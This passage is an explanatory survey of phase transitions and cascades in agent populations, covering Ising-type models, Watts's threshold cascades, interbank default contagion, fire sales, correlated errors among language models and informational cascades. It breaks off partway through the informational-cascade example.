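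4. Add up the probabilities. If K is large enough, exp(−2KL) falls much faster than L × 3^L rises, and the sum is small.

At K = 1 the sum is below 1 in 1,000 however far away the border is, so the border's influence never dies out. At weak coupling it does die out, so Kadanoff points out that there must be a transition at some coupling in between. *The Peierls argument for higher dimensional Ising models* (2014) extends the method to grids of three or more dimensions.

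Peierls's sum is too crude to locate the transition. In 1941 Hans Kramers and Gregory Wannier found a relation between the grid at weak coupling and the grid at strong coupling. Assuming there is only one critical point, they used this relation to predict its value. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gave the same value, 2K = ln(1 + √2), or K ≈ 0.4407.

On a line, an island of dissent has two ends, so its weight is lower by a factor of exp(−4K) whether it contains three agents or three million. Strong coupling therefore makes islands rare but doesn't keep them small. *Beginner's Lecture Notes on Quantum Spin Chains, Exact Diagonalization and Tensor Networks* (2025) compares the fixed reduction in weight from one boundary between yes and no with the number of places where the boundary could be, which is about N. In a long enough line, the number of places always outweighs the reduction.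 At K = 5, neighbours disagree on only one link in 22,000, but a line of a million agents still breaks up into about 45 blocs.

Külske notes that a line of agents can nevertheless order if every agent also influences distant ones and that influence weakens slowly enough with distance.

### Approaching the critical point on a grid

On the square grid with no lean, the correlation length is 1.6 steps at K = 0.3, 6 at K = 0.4, 23 at K = 0.43 and about 360 at K = 0.44. Raising K from 0.43 to 0.44 would change an agent's response to its neighbours by less than one percentage point, so a researcher who measured K from the agents' answers would need a very precise estimate to tell whether influence reaches 23 steps or 360.

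Exactly at the critical point, correlations fall as a power of distance, in proportion to r^(−1/4), and have no correlation length. Doubling the distance reduces them by only about 16%, and two agents 100 steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.22. Patches of agreement occur at every size up to that of the grid, and no size is typical.

Above the critical point, two stationary states exist on an infinite grid, one mostly yes and one mostly no. Within either state, the correlation between two agents again fades with distance once we subtract that state's averages. But there is no longer a guarantee that distant agents don't matter, because a distant border can still determine which of the two states the whole interior is in.

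### A pinned crowd and a typical crowd

On a tree, that guarantee fails when influence is still well below the strength at which we can normally learn anything about the centre from distant agents. With four neighbours per agent and K = 0.5, the centre says yes 96% of the time if every agent at some great distance says yes, and 4% of the time if they all say no. These percentages stay the same however far away those agents are.

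If the agents settle with none of them pinned, we can try to guess the centre's answer from the distant agents' answers, which lean slightly towards it. Added together, these leans grow in proportion to (3 tanh K)^r. But the sum of the answers also varies at random, by an amount that grows as the square root of the number of distant agents, or (√3)^r. The useful signal is the ratio of the total lean to this random variation, (√3 × tanh K)^r. It fades with distance unless √3 × tanh K exceeds 1, which requires K above 0.658.

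Probability theorists call this second threshold reconstruction. According to *Reconstruction of Random Colourings* (2008), when uniqueness fails, at least one pattern of distant answers carries information about the centre, and when reconstruction holds, a typical pattern does. For K between 0.347 and 0.658, distant agents could control the centre if somebody coordinated their answers, but their typical answers have no lasting effect on it.

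Coordinating the agents in the outermost layer would be a large undertaking, since they make up two-thirds of all the agents within distance r on this tree. Külske gives the size of this boundary as a rough explanation of why the influence of distant conditions persists so much better on trees than on grids.

### When the long-run state becomes hard to compute

Multiple stable states can also make it hard to calculate what a population will do. The best-understood example is the hard-core model. Each agent is either active or idle, and two linked agents are never both active, like radio transmitters that would jam each other. Every allowed pattern has a weight of λ to the power of the number of active agents, so a larger λ means a stronger tendency to be active. On an infinite tree where everyone has d neighbours, there is a single stationary state up to

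λ_c(d) = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d

which is 1.69 for four neighbours, 1.05 for five and 0.76 for six. Above this value the tree has two opposite states. In one of them, agents an even number of steps from the centre are mostly active and the others mostly idle, and in the other it is the reverse.

In 2006 Dror Weitz proved that below λ_c correlations decay on every network with at most d neighbours per agent, not just on the tree. An agent's long-run probability of being active then depends almost entirely on nearby agents. Weitz used this to design an efficient algorithm for approximating the sum of all the weights, from which the probabilities follow. Sly proved in 2010 that just above λ_c no efficient algorithm can approximate this sum for all such networks unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Hardly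 any computer scientist expects that to be true. When λ = 1, all allowed patterns are equally likely, and an efficient algorithm exists for networks with up to five neighbours per agent, but not for six unless NP = RP.

Sly's proof uses the two states as the positions of a switch. Each switch is a random network with two equal sides, in which links run only from one side to the other. Above λ_c, most of the active agents are on one side, and which side that is determines the switch's position. The proof replaces each point of some other network with one of these switches and wires them together so that linked switches tend to take opposite positions. The most likely arrangements divide the points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Finding such a division is a well-known NP-hard problem, and anyone who could efficiently sample the long-run state of the whole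 construction could solve it.

The change from easy to hard is gradual in a finite population. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) measures how long a simulation that updates one agent at a time needs to reach its long-run distribution on the worst network. If λ exceeds λ_c by a fraction δ, this time contains a factor exponential in nδ²/d, where n is the number of agents. For a million agents with four neighbours each, nδ²/d is 0.25 when λ is 0.1% above the threshold and 25 when it is 1% above. *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2024) shows that the simulation is still reasonably fast at the threshold itself.

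These hardness results are about the worst networks, so they don't show that a particular population is hard. Many networks above the threshold are easy, including a line, which is easy at any λ. The results also concern populations in which neighbours avoid being in the same state. For agents who prefer to agree, Sly points out that an algorithm by Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair efficiently approximates the sum of the weights at any coupling, even where a direct simulation would take exponentially long to cross between the two sides.

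We may also want to predict the short run instead of the long run. If we know the agents' response functions and current states, simulating the next hundred sweeps takes a hundred sweeps of computation on both sides of the threshold. Even an easy calculation may not determine the outcome. A well-mixed group with b = 1.5 that starts from an exactly even split ends up at 93% yes or 93% no with equal probability, and no algorithm can predict which.

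### Economies with more than one outcome

The economist Hans Föllmer applied the theory to markets in 1974. *A Gibbsian Approach to Market Demand with Locally Interacting Agents* (Engelage, 2005) works through a version with two goods, in which every agent wants only one of them. Which one it wants is random, with probabilities that depend on what its neighbours want. Föllmer showed that economists cannot always derive market prices from the characteristics of individuals, as they usually hope to, because "the microeconomic characteristics may no longer determine the macroeconomic phase".

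Suppose, for example, that every agent starts with one unit of each of two goods, wants only one of them, and trades away all of the other. If 90% of agents want the first good, the market clears only when that good costs nine times as much as the second. In the mirror-image state, agents have the same individual characteristics but 90% want the second good, so the first costs one-ninth as much as the second. Each state has a price that balances supply and demand, but nobody can work it out without knowing which state the economy is in.

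Engelage also rules this out if agents are sufficiently "inner directed", meaning that their neighbours affect them little compared with their own inclinations, or if they interact along a line.

*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) brought the well-mixed version into mainstream economics. Its agents value conformity and choose between two options by a logistic rule, each acting separately on what they expect the average choice to be. In equilibrium, the actual average m equals the expected one, as in m = tanh(bm + h). Several equilibria exist once the agents' desire to conform exceeds a threshold. The earlier working paper, *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (1995), suggests that this could explain large differences in behaviour between groups. For example, two neighbourhoods with the same incomes and preferences could have very different school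 dropout rates because they settled on different solutions of the same equation. This explanation is hard to test because the neighbourhoods might also differ in some way that nobody has measured.

### How much carries over to other agents

Real agents, whether people or programs, violate several assumptions behind these results. Influence is often one-sided, agents may have many options, and conditions may change before a population gets near its long-run state. Peierls's argument, Onsager's solution and the hard-core theorems all depend on pattern weights, which generally don't exist without mutual influence.

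The well-mixed result requires only that agents respond to the average. If their response function is symmetric between yes and no and steep enough in the middle, the even split is unstable. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent Based models* (2013) describes a transition in a setting far from magnetism, a simulated economy of firms and households in which a small change in conditions makes unemployment jump from low to high.

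The details still affect what kind of transition occurs. If a well-mixed group uses the corresponding rule to choose among three equally attractive options instead of two, the transition is abrupt, with the leading option's share jumping from one-third to two-thirds.

Physicists have a more general reply, called universality. Near a continuous transition, quantities such as m grow as a power of the distance from the critical point, and that power seems to depend only on a few general features, mainly the dimension of the network and the kind of states the units can have. Külske gives the power as 1/8 for two-dimensional grids, about 0.326 for three-dimensional grids, and 1/2 for four or more dimensions and for well-mixed groups. Experiments on real magnets in the 1970s supported universality, even though real magnets are far more complicated than the Ising model.

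Universality has serious gaps as a justification for applying the theory to AI agents. It is still a conjecture, and Külske writes that mathematicians have not been able to justify the physicists' main argument for it in its literal form. It also assumes that interactions are short-range, which isn't true of agents that all watch the same price. We shouldn't expect it to cover every local rule either. De Nobili measured how the peak in susceptibility grows with grid size for three language models and found a different power for each, whereas universality predicts the same power for all three.

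Small differences between agents can also prevent a transition. Külske describes a theorem by Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr on agents whose individual leans differ randomly from one agent to another but stay fixed over time. On a two-dimensional grid, such leans prevent the transition however weak they are. In three dimensions, the transition survives if the leans are weak enough.

Even where universality holds, it does not determine where the critical point is. The square grid and the line have different thresholds, or none, even when every agent has four neighbours and the same response function.

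## Cascades from a small shock, in theory and between banks

A population can align without being prone to cascades. It aligns when its agents keep reacting to one another until most hold the same state. In a cascade, one event in a quiet population triggers others, which trigger more, until a sizeable share of the agents have changed.

The well-mixed group with a total coupling of b = 1.5 settles with 93% of its agents on one side. If one agent briefly leaves the majority, it directly causes about 0.4 further switches on average, those cause about 0.16 more, and the disturbance dies out. A single event therefore hardly spreads, even though the group is strongly aligned. Conversely, a disease can spread widely through a population whose members have no wish to resemble each other.

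### The branching ratio

The branching ratio R is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. One event triggers R others on average, those trigger R² in total, and so on. If R is below 1, the average chain, including the first event, has

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

events. That is 2 events at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. The susceptibility of a well-mixed group, 1/(1 − b), came from the same sum.

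Individual chains vary a lot around this average. Suppose the number of events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent rare events. At R = 0.9, 41% of events trigger nothing, while just under 2% start chains of a hundred events or more. At R = 1, the chance that a chain reaches n events falls only as 1/√n, and about one chain in 125 passes 10,000. Above 1, the chance that a chain never stops in an infinite population is 18% at R = 1.1 and 80% at R = 2, so some chains die out even well above the threshold.

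R usually falls as a chain grows, because fewer agents are left to change. We can therefore use its starting value to determine whether a small shock can grow, but not how far it will spread.

When agents differ, a single average can be misleading. For example, an event at a hub might directly trigger, on average, 0.5 events at other hubs and 2 at ordinary agents, while an event at an ordinary agent triggers 0.1 at hubs and 0.2 at ordinary agents. These numbers form a matrix A, with one column for each kind of source. The expected totals are I + A + A² + …, where I is the identity matrix, and this sum is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. That eigenvalue is the factor by which the expected number of events eventually changes from one generation to the next. Here it is 0.82, so chains die out even though an event at a hub directly triggers 2.5 others on average. An event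 at a hub leads to 14 events on average, including itself, and one at an ordinary agent leads to 3.

Whether extra links raise this eigenvalue depends on what each link carries. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) show this in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* for false claims passed between equally susceptible agents. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, the eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the average number of links per agent. If every sender instead divides a fixed amount among its recipients, the eigenvalue is the same for all networks. Niu and colleagues also note that in a finite population the chance of a cascade changes smoothly as R passes 1, which is another finite-size crossover.

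### Three models of spread

Percolation is the simplest model of a cascade. Each link works independently with probability p, and an event reaches every agent connected to its origin by working links. On a tree where every agent has four neighbours, the event reaches an agent by one link and can leave by the other three, so R is 3p and the threshold is p = 1/3. Influence under the logistic rule starts to persist on this tree when tanh K reaches 1/3. On a square grid, where routes rejoin, the percolation threshold is p = 1/2. On a line, the threshold is p = 1 because one broken link stops the spread in that direction.

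In the contact process, agents can be reinfected after they recover. An infected agent infects each healthy neighbour at rate λ and recovers at rate 1. In a large well-mixed population, the infection can persist if an infected agent makes more than one infection attempt on average before it recovers. In simulations, this threshold is higher on a square grid (about 1.65 attempts) and on a line (about 3.3), because many attempts hit neighbours that are already infected. The infection always dies out eventually in a finite population, but above the threshold the time this takes grows exponentially with the population's size.

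In the voter model, each agent occasionally copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, whatever the majority thinks, so there is no threshold to cross. On an infinite grid of one or two dimensions, patches of agreement keep growing, and the chance that any two given agents agree approaches 100%. In three or more dimensions, both opinions coexist forever.

We can see why by tracing opinions backwards. An agent got its opinion from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on, so the opinion's path back in time is a random walk. Two agents must agree if their paths meet. Random walks in one or two dimensions always meet eventually, but in three dimensions the paths of two neighbours meet only 34% of the time. Starting from a random even split, neighbours therefore end up agreeing about 67% of the time. In a finite population everyone agrees in the end, but a single change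 of opinion usually doesn't spread to everyone. If 1,000 agents all have the same number of neighbours, a lone dissenter has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of converting the rest.

### Watts's threshold model

The sociologist Duncan Watts wanted to explain why a system can withstand many shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different. In his model, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), every agent starts in state "off", switches on when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours are on, and never switches off again. This rule suits decisions such as whether to adopt a new technology, where each neighbour matters less the more neighbours an agent has.

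Suppose φ is 0.18 for everyone. One active neighbour is then enough to tip an agent with five neighbours (20% of the total) but not an agent with six (17%). Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single active neighbour can tip it, so the vulnerable agents here are those with at most five neighbours.

Now switch on one agent in a large random network, where any two agents have the same small chance of being linked.

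1. Short loops are rare in such a network, so in the early stages hardly any agent has two active neighbours. Only vulnerable agents can pass the change on.
2. Following a link leads to well-connected agents more often than picking agents at random does. If p(k) is the share of agents with k neighbours and z is the average number of neighbours, or mean degree, a link leads to an agent with k neighbours with probability k × p(k)/z.
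3. If that agent is vulnerable, it exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. The branching ratio is therefore the sum of k(k − 1)p(k)/z over all k up to 5.
4. In a random network p(k) follows a Poisson distribution, and the sum simplifies to z times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3. It exceeds 1 when z lies between about 1.02 and 5.76.

The table gives the results for an infinite network. Its last column is based on Watts's simulations, in which a successful cascade took over practically the whole connected part of the network.

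| Mean degree | Agents with at most five neighbours | R | Chance that one random shock starts a cascade | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | 87% | 94% |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 | 87% | 98% |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | 70% | 99% |
| 5.5 | 53% | 1.11 | 38% | over 99% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 1.03 | 11% | over 99% |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | 0 | – |

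At the lower limit, the network is too fragmented for a shock to travel far. Cascades grow from zero as links are added, so the transition is continuous. At the upper limit, shocks usually stop at once, because most links lead to agents with too many neighbours for a single active one to tip them. But if a shock does spread through the remaining vulnerable agents, the others begin to have two or three active neighbours and tip too. Because the network is so well connected, the cascade then reaches nearly every agent. The size of a successful cascade therefore jumps from nearly the whole network to zero as z passes the limit.

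Watts simulated this with networks of 1,000 agents, a size at which the limits are slightly blurred. At a mean degree of 6.14, one shock out of 1,000 toppled the whole system, and the others caused only tiny disturbances. Anyone who had watched the first few hundred shocks would have thought the system safe. Large cascades are this rare only in a narrow range of mean degrees, though. In the table, 38% of shocks still set off a large cascade at a mean degree of 5.5.

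Watts found that varied thresholds widen the range of conditions in which cascades occur, because some well-connected agents are then easy to tip. Very uneven numbers of neighbours narrow that range, because the easily tipped agents have few links through which to spread a cascade. In such a network, however, a shock to a hub is more likely to start one. Near the limits of that range, a shock to an agent with 100 neighbours is about twenty times as likely to start a cascade as a shock to one with five.

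The condition doesn't require a hard threshold. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) gives a version that replaces "vulnerable" with the probability that an agent with k neighbours responds to one active neighbour. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measures that probability directly for language-model agents deciding whether to share a post. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) allows links of different strengths by using a matrix in place of a single R.

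### One source or several

In simple contagion, each contact has an independent chance of transmission, so one contact can be enough. Most models of disease work this way. Complex contagion requires several sources, as when people join a protest only after several friends have joined. Watts's model contains both, because the vulnerable agents need one source and the others need more.

More links help simple contagion but can hinder threshold contagion. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two for networks in which agents have similar numbers of neighbours. A disease spreads if its transmission rate is above 1/z, whereas a threshold cascade needs φ to be below 1/z. Raising z lowers 1/z, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. For φ = 0.18, this rule of thumb gives an upper limit on z of 5.6, close to the 5.76 from the full calculation.

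The arrangement of links also matters. Suppose agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and tip when two of their four neighbours are active. If two adjacent agents are activated, the next agent along is linked to both and tips, then the one after that, and so on round the ring. In a random network of a million agents with four neighbours each, two initially active agents almost certainly have no neighbour in common, so no other agent tips. For simple contagion, the shared neighbours on the ring would be redundant, because they give an event a second route to an agent it could already reach.

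*Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reviews studies of how clustering (many links among an agent's own neighbours) affects cascades. Clustering made cascades easier in one kind of network. In another, it made them larger within a certain range of mean degree and smaller outside that range.

Complex contagion also limits what we can learn from R. In the ring example, a single event never triggers another, so R is zero, but two adjacent events start a cascade that reaches everyone. An experimenter who tested the population one agent at a time would miss this risk.

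### Banks that lend to each other

When a bank defaults, the banks that lent to it lose money and may default in turn. Gai and Kapadia (2008) modeled this in an early version of *Contagion in Financial Networks*. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) shows that their model is Watts's model with one-way links.

In their main simulation, 1,000 identical banks each hold 20% of their assets as loans to other banks, divided equally among the borrowers, and 80% as outside assets such as mortgages. Each bank has capital worth 4% of its assets, and a lender recovers nothing from a failed borrower. A bank that lends to five others therefore loses its entire capital when one of them fails, but it would survive any single failure if it lent to more than five.

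Gai and Kapadia wiped out the outside assets of one random bank, repeated this in 1,000 random networks for each average number of borrowers per bank, and counted the cases in which more than 5% of banks failed. When the average was between three and four, this happened about 80% of the time. At each average above eight, it happened in at most five of the 1,000 networks, but when it did, every bank failed. They argued that real banking systems are near or above the upper limit for these cascades, since crises are infrequent and one study had found an average of 15 links per bank.

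A system above the limit is safe only while its banks keep their capital. In a large system with an average of ten borrowers per bank, R is about 0.3 if every bank has capital worth 3.9% of its assets. If a recession reduces that capital to 1.9%, banks with up to ten borrowers become vulnerable and R rises to 4.6, even though the links and the initial failure are the same. When the Bank of England published the paper two years later, Gai and Kapadia (2010) added that the system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone.

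The model assumes banks of equal size with similar numbers of links, which *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes as not typical of real interbank networks. In simulations of more uneven networks, the system withstands the failure of a random bank better, but the failure of a highly connected bank is worse, consistent with Watts's results.

### When dense links stop helping

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) keeps the network fixed and varies the size of the shock. In its model, banks pay depositors and other senior creditors first, then share whatever is left among the banks they owe. Losses therefore move through the network without wiping out whole loans at each step. If n banks each have the same amount of spare cash after paying their senior creditors, the critical shock is n times that amount, which is the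 most the banks can absorb together.

Suppose 100 banks each have 1 unit of spare cash and large debts to one another, and one of them loses 90 units. If it owes equal amounts to all the others, it absorbs 1 unit and each of the others loses about 0.9, so no other bank fails. If the banks form a ring, where each owes everything to the next, the loss shrinks by only 1 unit at each step and 89 banks fail.

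If the loss is 110 instead, each of the other banks in the fully linked network loses about 1.1, and all 100 fail. All 100 also fail in the ring. If the banks had formed two separate groups of 50, only one group would have failed, and the first bank's depositors would have borne the rest of the loss. As the shock passes the critical size, the fully linked network goes from being the most stable arrangement to one of the least stable, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a form of phase transition.

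Dividing the banks into groups sometimes causes more of them to fail. At a loss of 90, the two separate groups would also have lost 50 banks, whereas the fully linked network would have lost one. The best network depends on the size of the shock we expect and on whether we would rather protect banks or depositors.

The bank whose failure does the most damage need not be the largest or the one with the most links. Acemoglu and colleagues define the distance from one bank to another as the average number of moves needed to get from the first to the second, where each move goes to one of the current bank's borrowers, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its loan. After a large shock, the banks with a short distance to the failed bank default.

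### How far defaults spread in practice

Central banks have assessed this danger using data on actual or estimated loans between banks. They assume that one bank fails, write off what it owes, see whether any lender has lost more than its capital, and repeat until no more banks fail. Upper (2011) surveys these exercises in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and concludes that contagious defaults are unlikely, but that in some countries they cannot be ruled out and could bring down a substantial part of the banking system. According to Gai and Kapadia, studies of the United States and the United Kingdom found relatively little scope for contagion, while those of Germany and the Netherlands found somewhat more.

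Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, examine how much links between banks increase expected losses, without needing to know the pattern of those links. They compare a banking system with an imaginary one in which the banks have the same capital and outside assets but no links to each other. The increase depends mainly on the share of a bank's debts that it owes to other financial institutions, because depositors and other outsiders bear the rest of any shortfall.

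In European stress-test data, the highest such share was 43%. A shortfall of 1 at one bank therefore passes at most 0.43 on to other institutions, which together pass on at most 0.43², and so on. The total, including the original shortfall, is at most 1/(1 − 0.43), or 1.75. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of failing from its own losses, the links raise expected losses by no more than 1.75%. The bound holds even when banks suffer losses at the same time.

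Glasserman and Young also give an example of how hard it is for one bank's failure to cause others. A bank with outside assets of 150 owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four other banks, each with a net worth of 5. The first bank has to lose more than 80 before the other four fail, because outsiders bear five-sevenths of the shortfall. This assumes that all creditors rank equally. If depositors were paid first, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a loss of just over 30 would be enough. Glasserman and Young doubt that such a ranking is realistic, since banks and non-banks both hold deposits and bank debt.

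Their bound is limited to average losses, to which a very rare collapse adds little, and it assumes that banks seldom fail by themselves. If the chance of failure were 10%, as it might be in a crisis, the bound would be 17.5%. It also leaves out the costs of bankruptcy. Glasserman and Young (2016) show in their later survey, *Contagion in Financial Networks*, that losses can escalate if these costs are large enough. With a share of 43%, the bound breaks down once bankruptcy destroys an additional 1.3 units of value for every unit by which a failed bank's assets fall short of its debts.

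Regulation has since made single failures less dangerous. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its core capital. A bank that observes the limit and has its capital intact can survive losing its entire exposure to any one counterparty. Contagion through defaults then becomes complex contagion, which needs several failures at once or a prior loss of capital.

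### Fire sales and runs

The usual reply is that most of the damage in a crisis doesn't come from unpaid loans between banks. *Understanding Financial Contagion* asks why regulators worry so much whenever an institution is about to fail if interbank networks matter so little. It then examines how the interbank network operates together with another channel, the overlap between banks' investments.

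Banks that own the same assets can harm each other even if they don't lend to each other. In a fire sale, a bank that needs cash sells assets quickly, which lowers their price. Other banks that value the same assets at market prices then record a loss. This leaves them with too little capital for their size, so they sell too, and the price falls again.

We can calculate a branching ratio for this. Suppose banks want to keep their assets at L times their capital. If the price of their assets falls by 1%, they must sell about (L − 1)% of their holdings to restore the ratio. If banks own a share s of the asset, and selling 1% of all of it lowers the price by κ%, each fall in price causes a further fall that is

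R = κ × s × (L − 1)

times as large. With L = 20, s = 0.5 and κ = 0.05, R is 0.475, and an initial fall of 0.1% grows to 0.19%. If the market becomes less liquid and κ doubles to 0.1, R is 0.95 and the same fall grows to 2%. Above κ of about 0.105, nothing in this calculation stops the decline until buyers from outside step in. The shared price makes the banks a well-mixed population, however few loans connect them. Researchers have estimated a similar ratio from the timing of trades.

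Gai and Kapadia added fire sales to their model and found that contagion occurred over a wider range of networks and spread further. The effect was modest, partly because in bad cases most banks failed even without fire sales. Banks in the model also sold assets only after defaulting, which they acknowledged probably understates the problem.

The 2008 crisis offers some evidence for the reply. Glasserman and Young describe the days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt as closer to a funding run than to a series of defaults. A money-market fund that held Lehman's debt had to liquidate. Investors then withdrew from other such funds, including some with no exposure to Lehman, and short-term loans became scarce until the US Treasury guaranteed the funds. The insurer AIG had guaranteed pools of mortgages and other assets. It ran out of money before payments fell due on many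 of these guarantees, because their market value had changed and its counterparties demanded collateral. The Basel Committee attributed about two-thirds of losses from counterparty credit risk in the crisis to such changes in market value and a third to actual defaults.

This does not prove that a cascade of defaults was impossible. The US government rescued AIG because it feared one, so we cannot observe what would have happened without the rescue. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded that AIG's collapse could have brought down the banks it owed.

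The clearest case of damage without defaults or loans between the victims came a year earlier. In the first week of August 2007, some hedge funds that traded by quantitative rules had to raise cash, perhaps because of losses on mortgages, and sold the shares they could sell fastest. Many other funds with similar strategies and similar shares lost heavily within days, and some closed, although they had no contracts with the funds that had started selling.

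## Acting alike without influencing one another

The hedge funds that lost heavily in August 2007 affected one another through share prices. But funds with similar trading rules might also have sold at the same time because each reacted separately to the same news. An observer who saw only the sales could not have told which had happened.

Agents may act alike because each one's state pulls the others towards it. The coupling K measures this pull. They may also act alike because of a common cause, such as the same input, bias or underlying model, without influencing one another. Or each may copy the others because their choices are evidence about which option is better. This rational imitation is also a kind of influence, but it produces much more fragile agreement than a pull towards conformity does.

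### What a thousand correlated answers are worth

Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity. Their errors each have variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors consists of N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of rv, so the average has variance

v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of n independent estimates would have variance v/n. The group is therefore worth

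n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent agents. With r = 0.1, a thousand agents are worth 9.9 independent ones. A million are worth just under 10, because n can never exceed 1/r. Adding agents soon stops helping, unlike on a line, because a common cause doesn't fade with distance.

For a thousand agents, n falls smoothly, with no threshold, from 1,000 at r = 0 to 500 at r = 0.001, 91 at r = 0.01 and 10 at r = 0.1. A modest shared input is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1, such as one that gives every agent a 66% chance of saying yes on some days and a 34% chance on others, at random.

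### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts anyone who doesn't know the right one.

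Later studies also found strong overlaps in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone makes the same error about an event that nobody could foresee.

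Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for n to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall. Human panels were equivalent to between four and six independent judges across three datasets. This comparison favours humans, though, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so mistakes that most people make were counted as correct.

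An obvious remedy is to mix models from different families, but this may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, the answer is

pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, and 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower the shared figure to 8.2%. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared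 acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly.

### Does monoculture do harm in normal times?

A monoculture is a population in which most agents run on the same or closely related models. People usually worry that an unexpected shock would make all the agents fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can make decisions worse even without a shock.

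In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can rely on its own human evaluator or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use humans, the second firm often gets the first choice of an independent evaluator, who may have noticed someone the other missed. Under fairly mild conditions, there are algorithms that each firm should use regardless of what the other does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if neither used them. This can't happen if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

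The damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that applicants can benefit on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants who receive offers have more to choose from.

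Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. A high exclusion rate can also come from good decisions, because 20 perfectly accurate rankings would be identical and would exclude 75% of applicants.

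These results are about the quality of decisions in a steady state, so we can't infer from them whether a monoculture is prone to sudden collective change.

### When copying is sensible

An agent that cares only about being right may still have good reason to copy others. Two models from the early 1990s show how such copying can lead a whole group to the wrong answer. The economist Abhijit Banerjee developed one, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the other.

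In the simplest version of the latter, agents decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new tool, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent has a private signal that is right 60% of the time. The agent sees earlier agents' choices but not their signals, and tosses a coin if its evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the tool is good.

1. The first agent follows its signal.
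2. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If both adopted, the third agent should adopt even if its own signal is negative. That signal only cancels the first agent's positive one, and the second agent probably had a positive signal too. By the same reasoning, it should reject if both rejected.
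4. Since the third agent would have made this choice with either signal, its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after it. If the first two agents disagreed, the process starts again with the third.

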